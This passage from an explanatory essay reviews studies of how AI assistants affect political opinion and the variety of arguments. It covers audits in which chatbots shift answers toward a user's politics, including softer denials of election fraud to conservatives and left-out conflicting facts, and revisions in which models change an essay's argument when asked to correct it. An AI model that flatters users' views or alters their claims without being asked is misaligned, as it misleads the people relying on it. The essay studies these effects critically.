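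Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because changing a policy takes money and effort, and one that has survived may have advantages that a short question leaves out. But the questions included no such reasons, and the gap is large. PsyPost reports a related finding that models facing moral dilemmas preferred inaction more strongly than people do. The Waterloo researchers, though, found no strong sign of a preference for the status quo in advice about recipes or home heating.

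This bias favours whatever is already in place, so it has no fixed political direction. If it extends to housing, an assistant will tend to tell a tenant that her city shouldn't introduce rent control or, if the city already has it, that it should stay. Both answers could cite the same accurate findings from San Francisco.

### Different answers for different people

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) study how far a model adapts its answers to what the user tells it, which is separate from the default leaning discussed so far. Some adaptation is useful, since a landlord and a tenant may need to know different things about the same law. But two neighbours who disagree about rent control could each consult an assistant before a meeting and arrive with different facts, all true, each believing that a neutral source had backed them up.

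In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok by having another language model play 15 characters, one for each combination of five political identities and three conversational tones. The characters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology, and the researchers ran each version 100 times. A character ended the conversation with one codeword if it judged it had convinced the chatbot, and with another if it judged it never would.

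The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, according to the abstract of *AI Pandering*. That figure probably overstates what happens in everyday use. The characters had instructions to win the argument, and they judged for themselves whether they had won. They also argued for some positions that an accurate assistant could reasonably accept, such as the view that people have a right to question official medical claims. Bisbee and colleagues themselves call their estimates a ceiling, because real users express their politics less clearly than the characters did.

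The follow-up questions are more informative, because every character asked them in the same words. One was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT flatly said no in more than 85 per cent of its answers to centrists and liberals, but in only 60 to 70 per cent of its answers to extreme conservatives. The softer answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. Such an answer can be true and still leave more room for doubt than a flat no. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, whichever character asked.

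The chatbots also recommended different news outlets and books to different characters. Grok suggested conservative authors to extreme conservatives more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 4 per cent for extreme liberals. Tailored recommendations could have a more lasting effect than a tailored answer, because they influence where a person looks next.

Bisbee and colleagues examined 7,674 political conversations between people and ChatGPT to see whether real users get similar treatment. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), using 60 pairs of terms such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective. For each one-point rise in the user's score, ChatGPT's score rose by 0.32 on average. The figure barely changed when they compared only conversations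 on the same topic.

La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil put political questions to 21 models. They described the user as left-wing, as right-wing or not at all. Without a description, 20 of the models fell to the left of the midpoint on the researchers' scale, some only just, while Grok 4.1 fell to the right. All 21 shifted towards the user's politics when they were given a description. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B moved least, while Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano moved most.

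According to La Banca, the tailored answers contained no factual errors, but they left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view. The answers varied more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. The researchers suggest that developers' safeguards may explain the difference. *AI Pandering* points to a similar pattern, with the least tailoring where the consensus is strong and a wrong answer would embarrass the company. If so, companies can already keep their answers consistent on subjects they care about.

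Training for accuracy would not necessarily remove the remaining slant. Anderson Soares, one of the Brazilian researchers, notes that it is difficult to anchor answers to factual data on subjects without consensus. Fortune (2025) also reports that MIT researchers who studied 16 million answers about an election describe a trade-off between neutrality and responding helpfully to what users ask for.

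### How both findings can be true

Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots pull people towards the centre can hold alongside the audits' findings, because an answer can lean towards a user's opinion and still be more moderate than that opinion. He compared each answer with the opinion of the user who received it, while the audits compared the answers given to different users.

Suppose opinions on rent control are scored from −10 on the left to +10 on the right. An assistant's answer starts slightly left, at −1, and shifts by three-tenths of the user's score. The last row uses Burn-Murdoch's assumption that people move a fifth of the way towards the answer.

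| | Left-wing user | Centrist user | Right-wing user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion before | −8 | 0 | +8 |
| Assistant's answer | −3.4 | −1 | +1.4 |
| Opinion after | −7.1 | −0.2 | +6.7 |

An auditor would report that the assistant panders, because it told the left-wing and right-wing users different things, while Burn-Murdoch would report that it moderates, because the gap between those users shrank from 16 points to just under 14. If the assistant had given everyone the same answer of −1, the gap would have shrunk to just under 13. Tailoring therefore weakens the pull to the centre in this example, but cancels it only if the assistant copies the user's position completely. In the real conversations, ChatGPT's vocabulary followed the user's about a third of the way, which is consistent with partial tailoring, though vocabulary is only a rough guide to the opinion in an answer.

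The findings on conspiracy theories are consistent in the same way. An assistant can refuse to endorse a stolen-election claim for any user, as Burn-Murdoch found, and still deny it less firmly to users who seem to believe it.

But the last row of the table depends on how people respond. The right-wing user might take an answer of +1.4 as a sign that she was too far to the right. Or she might notice only that a well-informed source agreed with her, and move from +8 to +9. In the second case, the same answers would drive people apart. Neither the Financial Times analysis nor the audits can settle this, because they had no human participants.

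*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an adviser that cares about both accuracy and the user's comfort. Users who understand this can discount the predictable flattery, but they still learn less because the adviser's messages respond less to the facts. Users who underestimate the flattery mistake it for information, and their opinions polarise. The distortion matters most when what a person wants to be true differs from what she believes. A tenant who wants rent control to work but suspects that it reduces supply is more at risk than one who is already sure it works.

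Egorov and Sonin also propose a way to measure how much an adviser's answers depend on the facts, even when researchers can't change the facts. Researchers would vary what users say they want separately from what they say they believe. The Brazilian study gave models only a political label, which doesn't separate the two.

Some evidence from real people suggests that tailoring has little immediate effect. In a second trial with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed people's beliefs any differently from ordinary GPT-4o. This is surprising given how far models moved opinions in the persuasion experiments, but it may be because these participants were using the chatbot to research a topic and could steer the conversation towards the facts they wanted.

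## Do assistants narrow the arguments people meet and make?

An answer can be accurate and politically neutral and still be the same one everyone else gets. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked leading models for a proof and kept getting Euclid's. When they asked for a text about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

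All of these answers are acceptable, and Euclid's proof may be the best choice for a student who needs only one. But the models could have offered more. When asked ten times in the ordinary way for a well-known member of some profession, they gave only two to four different names on average. They gave many more when the researchers asked for several names at once, or for someone else each time. So people can get some of this variety by asking, but a student who doesn't know that other proofs exist has little reason to ask for one.

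Sameness could matter more on contested questions, where people often rely on each other to raise points they have missed.

### Five models, one argument

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by people and by AI models on the same contested questions. The human essays came from two series. *Room for Debate*, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, asked several people to answer one question in about 350 words each. Forums in the *Boston Review* consist of a lead essay and commissioned replies of around 1,150 words. The study used 1,039 essays from 195 of the Times debates and 448 essays from 61 of the forums. Five recent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, wrote 23,381 essays under three sets of instructions.

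In the default version, each model saw only the question and answered it several times. The researchers kept each model's most typical main argument. This gave them five arguments per debate, one from each company's model, to compare with the human writers' arguments.

The comparison uses a measure called the unique rate. Another AI model summarised each essay's main argument in one sentence, then rated how far every pair of arguments within a debate overlapped. Two arguments match if they are equivalent or overlap strongly, whatever their wording. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand, and each agreed with the model's result on 93 per cent of them.

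An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. The unique rate is the share of such arguments, but a large group gives each one more chances of a match, so the researchers compared samples of equal size, with at most five arguments. For an argument that has *d* matches in a group of *n*, the chance that it would be unique in a random sample of *m* is:

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

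Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The group's unique rate is the average of these chances.

Suppose nine people write essays, and a sample contains five of the essays. Seven writers each make an argument of their own, and the other two make the same argument. The seven are unique in every sample. Each of the pair is unique only when the other is left out. When one of the pair is in the sample, four of the remaining eight writers fill the other places, so the second is left out half the time. The unique rate is therefore (7 + ½ + ½) ÷ 9, or 89 per cent. If five models all make the same argument, their unique rate is zero.

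On average, 65.3 per cent of human main arguments in the Times debates were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' default ones. In the longer *Boston Review* essays the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 per cent, and the human share was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. The models' arguments were reasonable, but five companies' models kept producing the same one. About 77 per cent of the models' arguments in the Times debates matched something that at least one human writer had said.

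### What asking for variety restores

People who want ideas can ask for a range of them, so Kim and colleagues also told each model to write a set of essays that were as different from each other as possible. This changed the results, for example, in a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, to which nine people had contributed.

| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models by default (of 5) | Models asked for variety (of 5) |
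|---|---|---|---|
| Keep basic hygiene, but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Improve hand-washing to prevent illness | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Advertisers keep the obsession alive by exploiting social anxiety | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred, not a neurosis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
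| Sterility isolates people from each other | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By default, all five models recommended moderation. When asked for variety, four of the five raised the points about hand-washing and advertising, but only one made the cultural argument and only one the religious argument. The models also produced arguments that no human writer had made, such as the one about isolation.

The same pattern held across the Times debates. Asking each model for variety raised the share of its arguments that were unique, to between 45 per cent (GPT) and 82 per cent (Gemini). Across all human writers, the share was 61.9 per cent. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. All five models together produced 73.9 per cent of them, including nearly every argument that several people had made and about two-thirds of those that only one person had made.

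Some of the new arguments may be good. An argument that no human writer made is counted as a failure to recover the human range, even though a reader might learn more from it than from a familiar point. But the models sometimes added the same argument. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, all five argued that an influx of technology workers was needed to correct problems in government services, and none of the human writers had made that argument.

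### Invited writers are an unusual comparison

Editors chose the contributors to these debates, presumably in part because they would say different things. The panel on cleanliness included a writer on religious purification, whereas nine neighbours discussing the same subject might well repeat each other. The 65.3 per cent figure therefore reflects the variety that good editors can assemble, and the gap between models and ordinary people is probably smaller. The comparison is still fair for someone who would otherwise have read the newspaper's panel.

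Keeping only each model's most typical argument also removes some variety, since a model that usually recommends moderation may sometimes take a side. Five real users might therefore see a little more range than 3.4 per cent suggests. Kim and colleagues also measured how varied the arguments were, not how good they were, so a panel on vaccine safety could count as more varied than five chatbots because one of its members was wrong.

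Many users would also tell the assistant what they think. The researchers imitated this by giving the models a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and asking for an essay from that person's perspective. They looked at the supporting points in 16 debates where people and models had made the same main argument. Of the human writers' points, 41.0 per cent were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models' by default. When one model wrote on behalf of different people, 18.4 per cent of its points were unique. So users who bring their own conclusion may still get much the same reasons as others who share it.

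Kim and colleagues also report that people's supporting points were more concrete than models'. One person, for example, called for bicycle lanes with a physical barrier against traffic. Models more often appealed to what "research indicates" or to broad principles. The distinction is not always convincing, because one of the paper's examples of an abstract solution is making crime laboratories independent of the police and prosecutors, which is a fairly definite reform.

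Training may help explain the sameness. Developers often train assistants with reward models, programs that learn from people's choices to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Kim and colleagues tested two reward models and four other automatic evaluators on pairs of essays, one with a common argument and one with an unusual one. All six favoured the common arguments, in 59 to 75 per cent of debates. If developers reward assistants for answers that most people like, training may discourage arguments that only a few people would make. But common arguments may be common because they are good, and the evaluator that scored argument quality also favoured them.

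### More varied facts than before, but fewer than a web search

Models that reach the same conclusion could still give people different information. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) therefore counted claims rather than arguments in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. For each topic they used 200 differently worded requests, such as one for an essay. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

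They scored the result with a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here, pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. The score is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. A model that makes two claims equally often scores 2. If it makes one of them nine times out of ten, it scores about 1.4, because a reader will rarely see the other.

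By this measure, answers have become more varied. Newer models scored higher than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest increases in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. That counts against predictions that models would leave people with an ever narrower set of facts. But no model matched a web search. The top 40 Google results for a topic averaged 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model.

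The search results were thus 18.7 per cent more diverse than GPT-5's answers, which means GPT-5's answers were about 16 per cent less diverse than the search results. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a news release about the study, wrongly reports that GPT-5's answers were 18.7 per cent less varied. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may have narrowed or closed the gap.

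The comparison favours search in one respect, because hardly anyone reads 40 pages about a topic. Most people open one or two, and if they all open the same ones, searching won't give a community more variety than asking a chatbot. But the comparison also understates the variety search can offer, because the researchers typed in only the name of each topic and a curious person could try several queries. Comparing what a population learns from each would require weighting every page and answer by the number of people who read it.

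An assistant's design also matters. Models that drew on web pages before answering scored about 70 per cent higher than the same models working from memory, though Wright and colleagues warn that this advantage could disappear if AI-generated text fills the web. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same facts in the same words. On topics from five of the eight countries studied, English answers reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local-language one. For the other three, the difference was too small to be sure of.

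The growing variety of claims and the sameness of arguments can both be real, even though Kim and colleagues tested newer models than GPT-5. An assistant could mention an ever wider range of facts about rent control and still conclude every time that a city should try it cautiously.

### Better stories that resemble each other

People who read the same answer may still write or say different things afterwards. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* that writing with a model that favours one side can shift the writer's own opinion. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser studied how AI ideas affect a whole collection of stories. They had 293 people write short stories either alone or with ideas from an AI model, according to *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post that reviews the research. Readers rated stories by writers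 who could see up to five AI ideas as 8.1 per cent more novel than those written alone, but the stories written with AI ideas also resembled each other more.

Nobody involved has a reason to stop using the assistant, because each writer gets a better story and the loss of variety shows only when somebody reads the stories side by side.

Later experiments mostly agree. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies of people who made something with AI. On average, using AI made people's work more alike, and neither the choice of studies nor publication bias explained this. A shorter version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at d = 0.334, which is small by the usual standards. If you picked an AI-assisted piece and an unassisted one at random, the assisted piece would be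 more like the rest of its group about 59% of the time.

The effect was stronger when people had to generate ideas within a set subject than when they could think of almost anything. Arguing for or against rent control is closer to the first task, so arguments may converge more too. But most of this research concerns creative work, and de Rooij and Biskjaer describe the result as a reorganisation of creative diversity, not a loss of creativity.

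### Neutral essays from heavy users

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to work without AI and let the other 55 use a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and 27 had it write much of their text. An AI model then judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral.

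The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people without the chatbot. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. Their essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion and used about half as many pronouns, a sign of fewer arguments from personal experience. Light users' essays were similar in content to those of people without the chatbot.

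The paper describes this as a randomised controlled trial, but the researchers randomised only access to the chatbot, and participants with access chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a chatbot write for them, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. But if the light users took sides as often as people without the chatbot, the difference would shrink to about a third, and 100 people would be too few to reliably distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

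There is still some reason to blame the chatbot. In the Times debates that had two clear sides, Kim and colleagues found a strong position in 76.1 per cent of people's essays, but in 63.4 per cent of those that models wrote with no user involved. In the Silicon Valley debate, every default model's main argument began with "While". People who paste in such cautious text will tend to sound cautious themselves.

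A neutral essay can be as good as one that takes a side, since "it depends" may well be the best answer to whether money brings happiness. Neutrality is a problem if the writer has a view and the essay hides it. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays failed to convey what the writers thought, but they would have needed to ask each writer's opinion before the writing began to know that.

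### When an edit changes the argument

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether these effects also occur when people write their own draft and ask only for corrections. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the students had then revised their essays by hand. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

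This design shows what each writer would have done without the tool, which the experiment on money and happiness could not. The researchers compared meanings using software that turns each text into a point in space, with similar texts close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, mostly in one direction and into a region that had contained no human essays. From reading the edits, Abdulhai and colleagues judge that this direction was towards support for self-driving cars.

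An assistant could change a claim even when asked to revise only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". Claude thus treated the cars' advantages as given, though the student had doubted whether the cars were worth having.

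Such changes matter to anyone who relies on an assistant to tidy up a letter or a speech, but the paper makes them sound more typical than its measurements suggest. On one of its scales, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved essays by about 0.05, while its "minimal" edits moved them by 0.24 to 0.29. The prompt for the "minimal" edits asked the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which allowed more than minimal changes. In the main tests, the models had also read the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence, so they had reasons to alter the argument even when asked to correct grammar. There is strong evidence that models change an essay's content when asked to rewrite it, but much weaker evidence that they usually do so when asked to correct its grammar.

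### Alike in words or alike in ideas?

Many of these studies draw conclusions about how similarly people think from how similar texts are. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the fullest case for that inference in their opinion article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that models reduce the variety of language, perspectives and ways of reasoning that groups need to solve problems.

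They argue that models learn the most frequent patterns in text that over-represents wealthy, English-speaking countries, and that further training on people's preferences reinforces those patterns. When people use models to polish their writing, it becomes more alike, and it gets harder to tell an author's politics, age or personality from the text. Like Yang and colleagues, they expect feedback between people and models to narrow the range further.

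Books and schools have also spread standard ways of thinking. But Sourati and colleagues argue that a reader has to learn a method and apply it to her own problem, usually adapting it in the process, whereas an assistant can supply the finished reasoning. They concede that some standardisation is useful, because people who share a language and a style work together more easily and a standard language can reduce prejudice against dialects.

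Similar writing is weak evidence of similar thinking. If an assistant polishes letters from a landlord and a tenant, the letters may read alike while the two still disagree about everything. Likewise, a measure may detect less of an author's personality in her text even though she is thinking just as she did before.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, tested the distinction on computer code, where it is easier to separate how something is written from what it does. He analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, where contestants try to make the best predictions from the same data. The programs dated from 2019 to mid-2026, before and after ChatGPT's release.

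The submissions converged on one "seed", an arbitrary number that programs using random numbers often start from so that other people can reproduce the results. Programmers have long liked 42, the answer to life, the universe and everything in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. About 42 per cent of the submissions with a seed used 42 when ChatGPT came out, and 91.9 per cent did by May 2026.

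Burtch then compared whole programs in two ways. The first measured similarity in the literal code, such as the names of variables. The second used an AI model that places programs close together if they take a similar approach. To check the model, he built test programs that combined five methods with five naming styles, and the model grouped them by method. After ChatGPT's release, the literal code in each competition became more alike, but he found no significant change in how similar the approaches were. The same was true when he followed only contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain the result.

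His findings don't rule out some convergence in ideas. The estimate of how far apart the approaches were is imprecise, and the distance between them could plausibly have fallen each month by as much as it did for the literal code. A different measure, of how many distinct directions the approaches in a competition spanned, gives firmer evidence that their range did not narrow. But in competitions where more of the comments looked AI-written, both the code and the approaches were more alike, though the difference was about half as large for the approaches.

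Kaggle also rewards originality in a way that most writing doesn't. Contestants see their ranking, and a program that copies everyone else's method is unlikely to win. Someone writing to a council about rent control gets no score and may never see the other letters.

### What people leave to the assistant

Burtch suggests that choices converge when people leave them to the assistant, which is a more useful explanation than a general claim that AI does or doesn't narrow thought. A contestant who cares about the prediction method specifies it, but lets the assistant choose the seed and variable names. Burtch found the strongest convergence in routine code, such as loading data and drawing charts, and none in the commands that call machine-learning algorithms. He adds that approaches would converge too if people left those to the assistant.

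This fits much of the evidence on arguments. Kim and colleagues gave their default models only a question, so the models had to choose the main argument, and they nearly always chose the same one. Burtch's objection to studies of wording doesn't apply here, because the comparison looks at what the essays claim. But the comparison covers only what models write when nobody tells them what to argue. When the models were given a person's main argument, they still chose the supporting points, and those remained much alike. In the essay experiment, heavy users let the chatbot write most of the text, while light users wrote more of it themselves.

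An experiment at MIT suggests that people can change what they delegate. Jo and Raghavan randomly assigned people writing with AI to be rewarded either for quality alone or for writing something different from everyone else. According to Lee, the people rewarded for being different produced more varied texts. They copied fewer of the AI's sentences and used it more selectively, for example to develop an idea or correct a passage, but they didn't use it less.

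The range of arguments at the rent control meeting therefore depends largely on what people ask their assistants. A tenant who already wants to talk about her elderly neighbour's eviction can get help with the wording and still make a point that nobody else has. Another who asks what she should say about rent control leaves the choice of argument to the assistant, and many others at the meeting may do the same. None of these studies tracked how many members of a real community do each.

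## When does a loss of variety make a group reason worse?

If everyone at the rent control meeting repeats what an assistant told them, the meeting could still go better, because the assistant may know more than they do. Whether a group reasons worse when its members become more alike depends on how good their shared source is, how their errors are related and whether the question is still open. Most arguments about this rest on simple mathematical models, which can show how a group could go wrong but not how often real groups do.

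### One hundred and one voters

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest of these models in 1785. In his model, a group votes on a question that has one right answer and one wrong one. Each member is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Condorcet's theorem is that the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

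Suppose 101 people decide questions by majority vote, and each is independently right 60 per cent of the time. The group is right about 98 per cent of the time, because it is wrong only when at least 51 people make a mistake at once. Now suppose they all copy an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time. Each member is more accurate than before, but they all make the same mistakes, so the group is right only 90 per cent of the time. If the assistant is right 99 per cent of the time, copying it instead raises the group's accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent.

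In practice only some people would copy the assistant. The table shows how often the majority is right when the copiers vote as the assistant does and everyone else has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right.

| People who copy (of 101) | Assistant right 90% of the time | Assistant right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 93.4% | 99.3% |
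| 30 | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| 101 | 90.0% | 99.0% |

With either assistant, the group does best when a few people copy. Five or ten copiers add a block of well-informed votes, which the others can usually outvote when it is wrong. The others can almost never outvote thirty copiers, even though more than two-thirds of the group did not consult the assistant.

These figures overstate how well a group without an assistant does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people's errors are usually correlated even if they never speak to each other, because they rely on the same evidence, language and concepts. On some questions the shared evidence misleads most people, so each person is wrong more often than right, and a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between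 assuming that voters are independent and assuming that they are competent. Considering only cases in which people face the same evidence can make independence plausible, but in some of those cases the evidence is misleading and the voters aren't competent.

So people who use an assistant should be compared with people who read the same newspaper and share the same misconceptions. An assistant that corrects a common misconception could help such a group reason better even if everybody copied the assistant.

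### How many judgments do a thousand people make?

Most groups fall somewhere between full independence and pure copying. Suppose *n* people each estimate how much rental housing a city would lose under rent control, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

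effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of the average, which measures how widely the average would scatter around the truth. If each estimate has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has variance v ÷ n. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each person's error tends to be in the same direction as the other n − 1 people's errors.

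With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent people is about 10. Increasing the group to a million would barely raise that number, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ r. If the correlation were 0.01, the effective number for the same 1,000 people would be about 91.

The effective number of judgments doesn't measure how good each one is, so it doesn't show whether an assistant helps. Suppose an assistant halves everyone's typical error but raises the correlation from 0.01 to 0.1. The typical error of the group's average then grows by about half. The assistant would have to cut individual errors by about two-thirds to keep the group's error from growing.

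Studies of how similar AI-written essays are don't measure *r*, since two people can make the same argument because both are right. To estimate *r*, researchers would need to ask people who use assistants questions with known answers and check how often they get the same ones wrong.

### Working on the less promising idea

Unlike a vote, inquiry goes on for years, and people can lose interest in an idea before anyone has tested it properly. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic defence of dissent. Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain a part of the truth that the accepted one lacks. Even if the accepted opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. He also thought people should hear objections from those who believe them. An assistant can supply objections to anyone who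 asks, but it is a poor substitute for a person who sincerely holds them.

Mill was arguing against silencing people. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, shows that a community can lose useful variety even when nobody is silenced and everyone reasons well. In his story, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule, and they can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so they all choose it, and they still haven't found the structure.

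Kitcher supposes that a method's chance of success with *n* people working on it is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here *p* is the highest chance the method could ever reach, and *k* is how quickly extra workers help. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. The best number of people to put on the better method, out of *N*, is then:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k = 0.05, and the chance of success is at most 60 per cent for crystallography and 30 per cent for model-building. The best split is 57 chemists on crystallography and 43 on model-building, which gives the community an 83 per cent chance of success. If all 100 use crystallography, the chance is just under 60 per cent, because the last few dozen chemists add almost nothing.

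The community needs some chemists to use each method, even if all 100 agree about which is better. But a chemist who cares only about her own chance of being right has no reason to use the worse one. An assistant that accurately told each chemist her own best option would send all of them to crystallography. To get the better result, the assistant would have to consider what the other chemists were doing, or the chemists would need some other incentive to divide between the methods, such as more credit for a discovery that fewer people were pursuing.

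### Can people share too much evidence?

Zollman (2007) argues in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that a group can also fail because its members know too much about each other's results. In his example, four medical researchers must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one, which is in fact better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Only the last two are optimistic enough to try it, and by bad luck both get mildly discouraging results. If all four share the results, even the highest estimate falls to 46 per cent. They all then use the old treatment, which reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56 per cent, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

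In Zollman's computer simulations, researchers who each saw only two neighbours' results found the better option more often than researchers who all saw everyone's results, but they took much longer. People who all get the latest findings from an assistant at once resemble the second group.

In Zollman's model, sharing less helps a group only when the problem is hard. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman's new treatment worked 50.1 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent, so luck could easily hide the difference. In groups of ten, the benefit of sharing less disappeared once the new treatment's success rate reached 52.5 per cent. The benefit also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the sparse group found the better treatment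 in 100 per cent of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12 per cent, but the sparse group took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20, a delay few patients would want for so small a gain.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that people have worried too much about the result. It still matters where evidence is scarce and noisy. Housing policy may be such a case, since few cities try any given scheme and many other things affect rents. If assistants advised every city against housing allowances after two disappointing trials, a third trial might never happen.

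### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made the bolder claim that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individuals. They simulated 6,840 simple search procedures, each looking for the highest of 2,000 values by jumping ahead in its own pattern of steps. A group of ten procedures chosen at random did better than a group of the ten with the best individual results. Hong and Page attributed this to the best procedures being similar, so that they tended to get stuck in the same places. They also offered a theorem, which Page later said was as certain as 1 + 1 = 2.

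The mathematician Abigail Thompson disputes nearly all of this in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She shows that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Its assumptions guarantee that the whole pool working together always finds the answer and that the best member alone sometimes doesn't. They also make many copies of one member no better than a single copy. The theorem compares a group that almost certainly contains every member of the pool, including the best, with a group made up of copies of the best, so the first group wins because of how Hong and Page set up the problem.

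Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the typical random group, so she credits randomness with the benefit. This is a strong objection to the claim that more diversity is always better, but it doesn't show that diversity is useless, because the random groups were still more varied than the groups of best performers.

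Thompson is surely right that the theorem gives no guidance on hiring, since people don't behave like copied algorithms. She observes that ten copies of one algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would divide up the walls. But people who all paste in an assistant's answer behave more like the copies, so a hundred of them contribute only one answer, however good it is. We don't need a theorem to show this, and it gives no reason to prefer a diverse group of people who know less.

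### What if common knowledge gets cheaper?

In the models so far, the group's options stay fixed. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks what happens to a society's knowledge over generations if AI makes some of it easier to get. He represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose what to learn. They can sample from the whole curve, such as by reading a book or visiting an archive. They can also put in less effort and sample from an AI system, which draws only from the middle, or they can learn nothing. Society's picture of the curve comes from the 100 most recent samples.

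People in the model earn more when a sample brings the public picture closer to the truth, so looking for neglected ideas becomes more profitable. But they learn what each source is worth only gradually, from past results.

Peterson measures the gap between the public picture and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. He describes the gap at half price as 3.2 times the gap at equal cost, but on these figures it is more than four times.

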